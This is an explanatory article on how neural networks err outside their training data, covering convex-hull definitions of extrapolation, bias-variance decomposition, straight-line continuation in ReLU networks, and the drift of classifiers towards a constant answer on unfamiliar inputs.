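# Systematic and random errors of neural networks outside their training data

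## What makes an error outside the training data systematic

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which its makers set by fitting the function to examples. It returns an answer for any input of the right format, but its answers are often wrong for inputs that resemble none of the examples. People meet this problem when they apply a network to conditions for which they had no data, such as a hospital with different equipment or a chemical element missing from the database. The errors sometimes share a direction, so that someone who has seen a few of them can predict the next one and correct for it. In other cases they scatter, and averaging the answers of several networks removes much of the error. Whether the errors share a direction depends on what the network has learned and also, more than one might expect, on what one averages over.

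### A network as a fitted function

A network that predicts a car's braking distance from its speed takes a speed x as input and outputs a distance f(x) in metres. It is trained on a table of measured speeds and distances. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction error, commonly the squared difference between the predicted and measured distances, and the training procedure adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the average penalty. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, write the trained network as a function of the training set and the random choices made in training, such as the starting values of the weights. A second run with different starting values gives a somewhat different network.

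The training distribution describes which inputs the training examples are drawn from and how often each occurs. Here it might cover speeds from 20 to 100 km/h, mostly near 50. An input is out of distribution if the training distribution excludes it, as it does 140 km/h here, or makes it very unlikely.

A neural network computes intermediate numbers between its input and output. If the input is a photograph, the early layers reduce thousands of pixel values to a much shorter list of numbers, called the learned representation, and the last layer computes the answer from that list. Two photographs with the same representation get the same answer however different they look, because whatever the representation omits cannot affect the output.

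The network performs the same arithmetic far from its training examples as it does near them. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes this for networks whose output consists of straight pieces, where the outermost piece continues in the same direction beyond the last example. The paper traces confident and badly wrong predictions to this mechanism. If the car needs 100 metres to stop from 140 km/h and the network predicts 80, the signed error (prediction minus true value) is −20 metres.

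### Which inputs lie outside

Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the region covered by the training examples. With one input variable, this region is an interval, and the only complication is that it may have a gap. For example, a network trained on speeds of 20–40 and 80–100 km/h had no examples near 60. With two variables, one can plot the examples as dots and stretch a rubber band around them. The enclosed area is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the examples. By the textbook definition, prediction for any input outside the hull is extrapolation.

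In high dimensions, this definition can put almost every new point outside the hull. A point lies outside if, in any one direction, it is more extreme than every example, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has a huge number of directions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem of Bárány and Füredi for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. That is about 50 examples for 20 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. The theorem concerns the limit of large d, so these figures only indicate how fast the requirement grows.

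Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues passed ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, through a trained classifier that represents each photograph by 512 numbers. When they used 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test photographs lay inside the hull of the training photographs. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, only 1%. Since image classifiers do well on such test sets, they conclude that hull membership does little to predict whether an answer will be right, and they ask for a better geometric definition.

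Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the arithmetic but disputes the choice of coordinates. If a line segment is bent into an arc, the points along it leave the straight line between its ends and so fall outside the hull of those ends. Straightening the arc puts them back inside. Bonnasse-Gahot took small image classifiers whose last hidden layer has 128 numbers and trained a second network to compress those numbers. Eight numbers, or even four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the hull. With 16 numbers, about half lay outside, so hull membership could be compared directly with distance to the nearest training example as a predictor of misclassification. Distance predicted it well, and adding hull membership improved the prediction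 only slightly and inconsistently.

Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply by showing that data on a one-dimensional curve still fall outside the hull if the curve winds through many dimensions. The two results are compatible. Stretching or rotating the data doesn't change which points lie inside the convex hull, but bending can, so whether a point is inside depends on the choice of coordinates. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, found test images outside the hull even in a learned representation of 64 numbers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the distance to the hull was only 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter.

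Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) draw a practical version of the distinction for materials science in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They call a test set statistically out of distribution if some attribute differs in frequency from the training set, and representationally out of distribution if the test points fall where the representation holds few training points. Compounds of five or more elements are statistically out of distribution for a model trained on simpler ones, yet 92% of them fell in well-covered regions of the representation. When Li and colleagues removed every oxygen compound from training, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside those regions, and predictions for those were close to worthless. These percentages call for some caution because they come from a two-dimensional map of the representation, and Balestriero and colleagues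 found that maps of this general kind make isolated points look surrounded. Still, nearness to training examples in the model's representation, though an imperfect measure, tracks errors much better than whether a point lies inside the hull, and it makes extrapolation a matter of degree.

### Bias and variance at one input

Fix one input x with true answer y and train the network many times. Run s produces the function f_s, and f̄(x) is the mean of the predictions f_s(x) over all runs. Each run's error splits in two:

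f_s(x) − y = (f̄(x) − y) + (f_s(x) − f̄(x))

Square both sides and average over the runs. The cross term vanishes, because the deviations from the mean average to zero, and what remains is

E[(f_s(x) − y)²] = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var[f_s(x)]

where E denotes the average over runs. The first term on the right is the squared bias, the part of the error that every retraining repeats. The second is the variance, the part that changes from run to run. If y itself comes from a noisy measurement, a third term for the noise joins them.

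Suppose five runs predict 78, 80, 81, 79 and 82 metres for the car that needs 100. The mean prediction is 80, so the bias is −20 and its square is 400. The variance is 2, which makes the mean squared error 402. Now suppose the five runs predict 72, 128, 86, 114 and 100. The mean is 100, so the bias is zero, and the variance and mean squared error are both 392. The two sets have about the same mean squared error, but averaging the five predictions leaves an error of −20 metres in the first set and no error in the second.

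So far, we have separated systematic from random errors by repeating the training run. We can make the same distinction by repeating anything else that can be repeated, and the meaning of "systematic" depends on what we repeat.

| Averaged over | Systematic error | Random error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs, for one network | Same sign at input after input | Overestimates at some inputs offset underestimates at others |
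| Training runs, at one input | Retrained copies miss in the same way | Copies scatter around the truth |
| Architectures, at one input | Differently built networks miss in the same way | Each design misses in its own way |
| Repeated samples from one model, for one question | The same wrong answer each time | A different answer each time |

The same error can be systematic or random, depending on what varies between training runs. Suppose the true value is 100 metres, two networks trained on data set A predict 78 and 82, and two trained on data set B predict 118 and 122. If only the starting weights vary and the data set is always A, the bias is −20 and the variance is 4. If the data set varies too, the bias is zero and the variance is 404. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) shows a more extreme case in a simplified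 network that can be solved exactly. Averaging only over noise in the labels gives a bias that goes to infinity at the size where the network can just fit the training data perfectly. Averaging over the training inputs and starting weights as well gives a bias that stays finite and falls steadily as the network grows.

In practice, people usually check a network's reliability by comparing the outputs of an ensemble of networks, which typically differ only in their random seed. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) points out that such an ensemble cannot detect bias that its members share. Close agreement between the members is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

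For language models, the last row of the table matters most because one trained model can give different answers to the same question. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked a fixed model each question at least 30 times and computed the share of its error due to variance, which they call error-incoherence. This share is 0 if the model always picks the same wrong option and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency. In the 2025 models they tested, the share rose with the length of the model's reasoning. A share of 0 does not show whether a retrained copy would pick the same wrong option.

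*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) gave an early measurement of how error splits into bias and variance outside the training distribution. It used image classifiers trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and tested on pictures degraded by noise, blur or simulated weather. Bias and variance both rose, but bias accounted for most of the extra error, so retraining would repeat most of the additional mistakes. These mistakes could still differ from one picture to the next.

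### Why the data cannot fix the continuation

If f fits every training example, and g is any function that equals zero throughout the window the examples came from, then f + g fits them equally well, whatever values g takes outside the window. So for any input outside the window and any number, some function fits the training data perfectly and returns that number there. The data alone therefore cannot determine the extrapolation, and neither can any score computed inside the window, because all these functions get the same score.

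Even simple functions can be close on the training interval and far apart outside it. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare x² with 4^(x−1) on the interval from 1 to 2. The two agree at both ends and differ by 0.25 in the middle, but at x = 10 one gives 100 and the other 262,144. With noisy data, telling such functions apart takes many examples. If two candidates have a root-mean-square difference of ε and the noise has standard deviation σ, no test on n examples can guarantee the right choice with probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. For a difference of 0.01, noise of 1 and 100 examples, that is 52%, barely better than guessing. A million examples would be enough to distinguish these two candidates, but would not rule out any f + g.

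When several functions fit the training data equally well, a learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some functions over others, determines which one it learns. Aguilar and colleagues fitted straight lines to noisy samples of x² after transforming the data in two ways. Taking logarithms of both variables assumes a power law, while taking the logarithm of the output alone assumes exponential growth. Inside the training window, the error was 1.0% for the power-law fit and 3.2% for the exponential fit. Outside it, between x = 2 and x = 10, the errors were 3.2% and more than 9,999%.

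*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes the poor extrapolation of neural networks to how little they assume about the process behind the data. Their designers do state few assumptions explicitly, but the architecture, starting weights and training procedure together determine how a fitted network extrapolates. If these strongly favour one extrapolation, every run produces it, and when it is wrong, the error is systematic across runs. If they constrain it only weakly, the extrapolation depends on the random seed and varies from run to run.

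In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 networks to read properties such as size and position from simple images. When a property lay beyond its training range, the networks strongly tended to return a value from inside the range. They therefore tend to underestimate the size of a shape larger than any in training, so one can predict the sign of the error before seeing the picture.

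Holomorphic functions are so smooth that their values on a small interval determine them everywhere, which rules out every g that is zero on the window and nonzero beyond it. In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) prove that for certain classes of holomorphic functions, the error outside the training region shrinks steadily as examples accumulate, even if every test point lies outside. They also calculate how far one can extrapolate for a given degree of smoothness. This is a reason to be less pessimistic about extrapolation, especially in physics and engineering, where many solution functions are smooth enough. But x² and 4^(x−1) are both holomorphic too, so with finite, noisy data, controlling the continuation takes a quantified smoothness condition. That condition has to come from knowledge of the problem, because measurements inside the window cannot establish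 it.

### Four sources of a patterned error

A run of underestimates can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

The most familiar cause of systematic error is uneven training data. If only one braking test in twenty took place on a wet road, a network with no input for road surface will mostly fit the dry-road tests and predict stopping distances that are too short in the rain. Changing only the mix of examples tests whether this is the cause. Adding more data of the same kind may make the error worse. Li and colleagues trained models on compounds without hydrogen and tested them on predicting the formation energies of compounds with hydrogen. The errors centred on zero when the models were trained on 1% of the available data, but shifted towards overestimates when they were trained on all of it. The average size of the error grew fivefold as the training set grew from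 ten thousand to a million examples. They interpret this as overfitting to the training domain and leave the root cause open.

The loss function can make errors systematic even when the training data are perfectly representative. For example, a place might get no rain on 90% of days and 10 mm on the rest, with nothing observable the day before to distinguish them. The constant forecast with the lowest squared loss is the mean, 1 mm. With absolute loss it is the median, 0 mm, which is too low by 1 mm on average. To test whether the loss function is the cause, researchers can refit the model with another loss and check whether the errors change by the calculated amount.

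The way cases are selected for evaluation can make errors systematic even when the network has no fault. If the 1 mm forecast is scored only on days when it rained, every error is −9 mm, though the forecast was the best available under squared loss. Studies of record-breaking weather have to account for this effect. The choice of tests can also mislead. Li and colleagues ran over 700 tests, each of which withheld some chemical or structural group, and found good performance in most of them because the withheld materials lay close to others in the training set. A researcher who picks a few such tests by intuition can easily conclude that a model extrapolates when it has only interpolated. The remedy is to choose cases without looking at the outcomes and to check how far they lie from the training examples.

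The last factor is the learned representation. A model that gives each chemical element an arbitrary label has no basis for predictions about an element absent from training, but one that describes elements by properties such as electronegativity can relate the new element to similar ones. Fu, Omee and Hu (2024), in *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, replaced arbitrary labels with such properties and got better predictions outside the training distribution, especially with small training sets. A test for the effect of representation should keep the examples fixed, change only how the network describes them, and check whether the error changes as predicted. Aguilar and colleagues ran such a test on a sine curve, and the right description cut the error outside the training window from 155.9% to 0.3%.

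Their hospital experiment is more instructive because it includes a control. They trained a network to detect tumours in stained tissue images from three hospitals. Accuracy here is the probability that the network scores a random tumour image above a random normal one. It was 0.998 at the training hospitals and 0.754 at a hospital left out of training. Redrawing every image in one standard pair of dye colours raised accuracy at the left-out hospital to 0.984, as expected if differences in staining caused the gap. An arbitrary recolouring of the same mathematical form lowered it to 0.631, so changing the colours was not enough by itself. But simply rescaling each image's colour channels, with no model of the dyes, raised accuracy to 0.987. The experiment therefore suggests that colour differences between images caused the gap, but it gives no special support to an explanation based on the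 chemistry of stains.

A negative result is harder to interpret. Aguilar and colleagues also trained models on planets close to their stars and predicted the orbital periods of planets far from theirs. Logarithms of the inputs are the right representation because Kepler's third law is a straight line in them. A straight-line fit on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%, but a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%, compared with 79.0% on the raw values. The representation would have seemed a minor part of the problem if only the network had been tested.

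## A curve fitted on an interval and continued beyond it

A network with one input and one output is the easiest kind to study outside its training data, because its whole behavior can be plotted as a single curve. The training examples keep the curve close to the truth within the training interval, but beyond it the shape depends largely on the type of unit the network is built from. For one very common type, school algebra is enough to work out the error.

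### Why ReLU networks continue in a straight line

A unit of a network multiplies its input by a weight w, adds a constant b and applies a fixed function to the result. In a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, that function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the unit outputs max(0, wx + b). Its graph is flat on one side of the point x = −b/w and slopes on the other. A network with one layer of n such units adds up scaled copies of them:

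f(x) = c + a₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙ·max(0, wₙx + bₙ)

Straight lines add up to a straight line, so f bends only where one of its units does. Between two neighbouring bends, its slope is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units that are non-zero there. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains why deeper networks have the same form. Each further layer scales, adds and clips functions that already consist of straight pieces. The result has more pieces, but still finitely many, so the outermost ones go on forever.

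The last piece could still begin far outside the training interval, but training makes this unlikely because it depends only on predictions at the training examples. If a unit bends beyond the last example and is zero at every example, small changes to its weights leave the loss unchanged, so it stays where the random starting values put it. If it is instead non-zero at every example, it contributes a straight line there, and the fit does not depend on where the unit bends. The examples therefore create no new bends outside the interval, although a few may remain from the start.

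*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) studies networks that have one layer of ReLU units plus one linear unit and pass through every example with the smallest possible weights. These networks don't bend beyond the last example, because deleting a ReLU unit that bends there, or replacing it with the linear unit, would lower the weights without changing the fit. Between neighbouring examples, the shape depends on the curvature estimated from the data at each of them. Where the two estimates have opposite signs, the network joins the examples with a straight line.

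### The error on x²

Take f(x) = x² with training examples from −3 to 3, and suppose the network's last piece runs from (2, 4) to (3, 9). Its slope is 5, so beyond 3 the network predicts 9 + 5(x − 3) = 5x − 6. The signed error is

(5x − 6) − x² = −(x − 2)(x − 3)

Between 2 and 3 the error is positive and at most 0.25. Beyond 3 it is negative, and its size grows roughly with the square of the distance. Anyone who knows the true curve and the two ends of the last piece can calculate the error without running the network.

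More examples would let the network use a shorter last piece, but this would reduce the error only a little. As the piece shrinks towards the point (3, 9), its slope approaches 6 and the error approaches −(x − 3)².

| x | True value | Prediction, last piece from 2 to 3 | Prediction, very short last piece at 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| 6 | 36 | 24 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 | 51 |

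*Exactness at Inference* measured how extra training data affect the error inside the interval, using networks of 12 ReLU units. Going from 5 to 150 examples cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the gain came from placing them better. Extra data bring no such gain outside the interval, where the error tends to a fixed curve instead of to zero.

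This error is systematic across inputs, since every prediction beyond 3 is too low. It is also nearly the same across training runs. If retraining moved the last slope by up to 0.2 in either direction, the predictions at x = 10 would range from 42.6 to 45.4, all about 55 too low.

The sign of the error depends on the curvature of the true function. A straight continuation falls below a curve that bends upwards, such as x², and rises above one that bends downwards, such as √x. If the true function is also straight beyond the data, there may be no error. *Exactness at Inference* reports that a ReLU network trained on |x| around its corner at zero extrapolates almost perfectly. A sawtooth with fifty teeth also consists of straight pieces, but a network trained on three of the teeth does not reproduce the other 47.

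### Units that level off

A tanh unit applies a smooth S-shaped function that approaches −1 on one side and 1 on the other. Far from the data, every unit with a non-zero weight is close to one of these limits, so the sum is close to a constant. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that, at any depth, ReLU networks approach a straight line and tanh networks approach a constant, so neither can continue a wave.

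The constant can differ from the value at the edge of the data. *Exactness at Inference* trained a network of 64 sigmoid units, which have the same S shape but run from 0 to 1, on x² from −3 to 3. Its output kept rising past the edges, where x² is 9, and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. At x = 10, where x² is 100, the output is almost 80 too low, a larger error than the straight line's.

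Many language models use GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU. The GELU network trained on x² grew on both sides of the training interval, although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side and approaches a sloping line on the other. This is because fitting a symmetric curve generally takes some units that rise to the left and others that rise to the right. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

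### Many inputs, and structure built in

Having finitely many linear pieces guarantees only that a ReLU network's output eventually becomes straight. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this happens quickly for networks with one hidden layer trained with squared loss, in an idealised limit where the layer is infinitely wide and the training steps are infinitely small. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and at distance t it differs from that constant by at most order 1/t.

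They then tested ordinary networks with more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions and followed the output from the edge of the training region to ten times its radius beyond. In over 96% of cases, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the output. As expected, the networks extrapolated well on linear functions and badly on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

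Even when the target is linear, how well a ReLU network extrapolates depends on its training data. Xu and colleagues proved that the network recovers a linear target everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted some input variables to negative values during training, the errors outside the training data became much larger. Linear regression works on such data because it has a single slope for each input variable, whereas a ReLU network can have different slopes in different directions.

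These results also explain why some networks extrapolate well on tasks that are far from linear. A graph network works on points joined by links, and it updates the numbers stored at each point by passing its neighbours' numbers through small ReLU networks. Consider the task of finding shortest routes. A standard algorithm repeats one step, in which d(v) is the current distance to point v and w(v, u) is the length of the link from v to u:

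d(u) = minimum over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v, u)]

When a graph network sums over neighbours, its ReLU parts have to approximate the minimum, and the approximation fails outside the training range. Building the minimum into the architecture means the ReLU parts only have to learn an addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks with the built-in minimum extrapolated much better to graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and link lengths.

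They got a similar improvement by changing only the inputs. The network had to predict how bodies move under gravity from their masses, positions and velocities. For each pair of bodies, they added the other body's mass times the displacement, divided by the cube of the distance, as in Newton's law. This added no information, since the network could have computed it from the original inputs. It clearly improved predictions for unseen masses and distances, because the remaining step was linear, but made less difference within the training range.

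### Why confidence rises far from the data

A classifier outputs a score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities according to the differences between them. In a ReLU classifier, every score eventually becomes a straight line as the input moves outwards. The class whose line has the greatest slope ends up with the highest score, and its lead grows without limit. Its probability therefore approaches 100%, even though the calculation uses no evidence about the distant inputs. For example, if there are two classes and the lead is 0.5 per unit of distance, the probability is 99.3% at distance 10, where the lead is 5, and 99.995% at distance 20, where the lead is 10.

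Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence approaches 100% along almost every direction, provided no two classes have scores with identical slopes. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only makes this happen farther from the training data. They contrast these networks with ones whose units respond to how close an input is to particular training examples. Far from all examples, the outputs of those units fall to zero and the probabilities become equal.

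The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to photographs. Classifiers with many inputs often drift towards a constant answer instead.

### The sine and its polynomial

In their experiment on the sine curve, Aguilar and colleagues varied the target as well as the description of the input. The alternative target was the polynomial

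x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

which consists of the first five terms of the sine's Taylor series. On the training window, from −π to π, it differs from the sine by at most 0.007. At 3π, where the sine is zero, the polynomial is about 796.

The networks had five layers of 256 tanh units and were tested between π and 3π. The errors below are relative to the average size of the true values, so a network that always output zero would have an error of 100%.

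| Training target | Input | Error in the window | Error outside, against the sine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sine | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Polynomial | x | 0.6% | 154.3% |
| Sine | sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Changing the target barely affected the error outside the window, as expected when the two targets are almost identical inside it. The networks given x followed neither curve. Changing the input description while keeping the target and architecture fixed removed almost all of the error, so the representation was clearly a cause here. The new description works because x and x + 2π have the same sine and cosine, so every test input gives the network the same two numbers as some input from the window.

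The result is less impressive as a remedy because one of the two inputs is already the answer. The same inputs would have been useless for the polynomial, since they help only when the target repeats every 2π. Any function of sin x and cos x has the same value at 3π as at π, so a network fitted to the polynomial would return a value near zero at 3π instead of 796.

Aguilar and colleagues tested partly wrong assumptions on periodic functions of several inputs. Outside the training window, features with a frequency 10% too low gave an error of 0.258, compared with 0.008 for exact features and 0.554 for no features. Inside the window, however, the features with the wrong frequency fitted better than the exact ones. When four inputs interacted, exact features for only some of them gave larger errors (0.503 to 0.599) than no features (0.353).

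One way to choose between candidate descriptions is to test them on a strip of held-out data just beyond the examples used for fitting. In 300 trials on the sine, this method picked the sine and cosine features every time. Cross-validation, which scores each candidate on held-out examples from within the fitting range, picked them in 81.3% of trials and a polynomial in the rest. The strip helps only if the candidates' predictions already differ there.

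### How far a guarantee can reach

Fitting a parabola to the examples of x² would have continued the curve exactly, because x² is itself a parabola. A guarantee for extrapolation needs similar assumptions about both the true function and the fitting method. Adcock and colleagues assume that the true function is holomorphic. The larger the region of complex numbers to which it extends smoothly, the farther one can extrapolate.

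With one variable and training inputs from −1 to 1, the region is an ellipse whose size is given by a number ρ. Polynomial fits can converge to the true function out to a distance ω from the centre if ω + √(ω² − 1) is less than ρ. For 1/(x + 3), which blows up at −3, this allows any ω below 3. But small errors grow rapidly outside the training interval. For a polynomial of degree n, this growth is at most n(ω + √(ω² − 1))ⁿ, which is about five million for degree 10 and ω = 2. A lower degree limits the growth but makes convergence much slower.

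For functions of many variables, Adcock and colleagues assume that the function is increasingly smooth in the later variables. The error outside the training range can then shrink at the same rate as the error inside it, up to a certain distance. For one test function of 32 variables, their theorem guarantees convergence out to 1.34 times the training range. Polynomial fits still converged at 1.8 times the range, so the theorem's condition may be stricter than necessary.

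They also trained standard tanh networks on a formula for an electronic circuit. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of about 2.5 within the training range and about 1.5 over a region 1.3 times as wide. This is compatible with tanh networks levelling off far outside the training range.

But no theorem covers those standard networks. The proof concerns specially constructed networks that imitate polynomials and whose hidden weights are restricted to certain values. Building them requires knowing in advance how far out the test inputs will lie, and the proof assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss. A smooth true function is not enough by itself to ensure accurate extrapolation. For example, x² is holomorphic everywhere, but a ReLU network that continues it in a straight line is off by 49 at x = 10, however many training examples it has.

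Noise also limits the guarantee. If the measurements are off by up to χ, the guaranteed error bound is proportional to χ raised to a power less than one. With a power of 2/3, measurements accurate to one part in a million would guarantee an accuracy of only about one part in ten thousand.

*Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (Wei, Zampetakis and Sous, 2026) bounds the error outside the training data without using any true values from there. The bound requires the error to be a combination of a fixed list of functions, such as powers of x up to some degree. One can then calculate the largest possible ratio of the mean squared error outside the data to that inside. For example, if the error is a straight line, the training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the new ones from 1 to 3, the ratio is at most 7 + 4√3, or about 13.9. Without such a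 restriction, the ratio has no limit. The functions must be chosen before training, so the method does not cover neural networks, which learn their own.

Wei and colleagues fitted data from one side of a phase transition and predicted the other side. In a model of a magnet, the energy has one minimum above the critical temperature and two below it. Polynomials fitted only to data from above the critical temperature reproduced the two minima and predicted that temperature with an error of 4.7%, while a neural network did not reproduce the two minima and had an error of 15.7%. Across the five systems they studied, the neural network had larger errors than the polynomial and kernel methods in four.

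The exception was a fluid heated from below. The training data covered strong heating, where the fluid circulates. The test data covered weak heating, where the fluid is still and its temperature profile no longer depends on the heating. The tanh network predicted the temperatures best because its output levelled off to a profile that barely changed with the heating. But it misplaced the onset of circulation by 10.8%, while the other methods were off by 5.0% or less.

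## Image and text classifiers that drift towards a constant answer

Because pixel values are bounded, an image becomes unfamiliar mainly through changes in its content, such as blur, noise or an unusual drawing style. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that a network's predictions usually become more alike as such inputs become less familiar. The predictions move towards a single answer that anyone with the training labels can calculate without seeing the new inputs.

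### The best answer that ignores the input

Suppose a network had to give the same answer f to every input. With training labels y₁ to y_N and a loss L, its best choice would be

f* = the f that minimises (1/N) · [L(f, y₁) + … + L(f, y_N)]

Kang and colleagues call f* the optimal constant solution. The 1 mm rain forecast in the first section is an example. For squared loss, f* is the mean label. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes each gets a probability of 10%. For a third loss, used to train networks that predict both a value and its standard deviation, f* is the mean and standard deviation of all the labels, so as a network drifts towards it, its predicted uncertainty grows.

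If a prediction drifts a fraction λ of the way from the true value y to the mean label ȳ, its signed error is −λ(y − ȳ). For example, a network that estimates ages from photographs, with a mean training age of 35 and λ = 0.5, would put a 75-year-old at 55 and a 15-year-old at 25, errors of −20 and +10 years. The errors average to zero over a test set with the same mean age, but each person's true age determines the sign of the error. Averaging an ensemble of networks trained on the same labels would not remove these errors, because the networks would all drift towards the same mean.

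### Measuring the drift

Kang and colleagues used the three losses above to train networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon product reviews. The test data differed from the training data in various ways. For example, sketches replaced photographs, skin images came from patients in other countries, and faces were blurred by increasing amounts.

A second, simple classifier, trained to distinguish test inputs from training inputs, measured how unfamiliar each test set was. The score is the average probability this classifier assigns to the correct source, ranging from 0.5 if it cannot tell the two sets apart to 1 if it always can. As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant for all three losses and for both images and text.

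Shrinking raw outputs cannot explain why the networks that predicted a standard deviation predicted a larger one for less familiar inputs. In a classifier with balanced classes, shrinking outputs would look the same as a drift towards a constant answer, because equal scores turn into equal probabilities.

Kang and colleagues point out that the score can mark a test set as unfamiliar even when the network handles it well. This happens when the set contains only one kind of training image, which makes it easy to tell from the full training set. The Amazon test has a more serious problem. To make the shift larger, they kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the predictions closer to the class frequencies, even if unfamiliarity had no effect. The reviews were also the only dataset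 on which they used a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, so the evidence for transformers is much weaker than for convolutional image networks.

### How the input loses its influence

A layer multiplies the numbers it receives, its features, by a matrix of weights and adds constants called bias terms (unrelated to bias in the sense of repeated error). For example, a last layer might receive two features and output 5 + 3 × the first feature, where 5 is also the mean training label. A familiar input with features (2, 0) gives 11. An unfamiliar one with features (0.2, 1.99) has the same length, 2, but lies almost entirely along the second feature, which has a weight of zero, so the output is 5.6, close to the mean label. In a deep network, this loss can happen at every layer, so that less and less of the input gets through and the bias terms determine most of the output.

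Kang and colleagues looked for each of these steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits and a larger one trained on CIFAR-10. They rotated the digits and added noise to the CIFAR-10 images.

- The more unfamiliar the input, the smaller the share of its features that lay in the directions the weight matrix amplifies most.
- The features after multiplication by the weights were smaller than for training inputs, at least in the later layers, and the gap widened from layer to layer.
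- With the input's contribution at a late layer set to zero, the remaining constants produced an output close to the optimal constant, under both cross-entropy and squared loss.

The same trends appeared in a network trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions. The measurements are consistent with each other, but they are correlations. Enlarging the features of unfamiliar inputs and checking whether the predictions move away from the constant would test the cause more directly.

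Their theorem covers a much simpler setting, in which a ReLU network without bias terms is trained in infinitely small steps to sort inputs of length at most 1 into two classes. If the network is deep and wide enough, each of its weight matrices ends up responding to little more than one direction. If an input's features at any one layer have almost no component along that layer's direction, the final output is small. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that this happens with unfamiliar inputs because training never adjusted the weights to them, but the theorem does not prove this.

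A second result is that, when one bias term is added at the end of the network, its value depends only on the labels of the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The term therefore matches the optimal constant only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

### When the features do not shrink

Deliberately constructed inputs do not produce this drift. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to increase the classifier's loss, the features grew at every layer and the predictions moved away from the constant, probably because the alterations push the features towards the directions the weights respond to. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) started from a black image, changed one random pixel value at a time and kept each change that raised the classifier's confidence in a chosen class. Within 50,000 attempts per class, the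 median confidence reached 98% for a convolutional network and 99.6% for a transformer, although the images remained almost entirely black. Because a search produced these images, they are weak evidence of how a network treats a typical unfamiliar photograph.

A more troubling exception occurs without anyone searching for it. The networks that estimate age drifted towards the constant when Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, but not when they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Instead, the features grew in magnitude and the predicted ages rose. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, this error is as systematic as the drift, but its direction comes from a learned cue rather than the mean label, so it would be hard to predict without knowing that cue.

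Later results differ on how general the shrinking is. *DAVIS* (2026) reports weaker and more uniform features for unfamiliar inputs across several architectures. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025), a classifier with only two features, trained on CIFAR-10, placed photographs of house numbers near the origin. But Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that, in a range of ImageNet models, natural photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes often had larger features than ImageNet's own photographs, while noise images tended to have smaller ones. They note that the earlier evidence for shrinking came mostly from simple networks trained for unusually long.

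This is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar inputs generally have small features, but it does not refute the drift towards a constant answer. In the example above, the feature vector (0.2, 10) is five times as long as the familiar (2, 0), and the output is still 5.6. So the direction of the features may matter more than their size.

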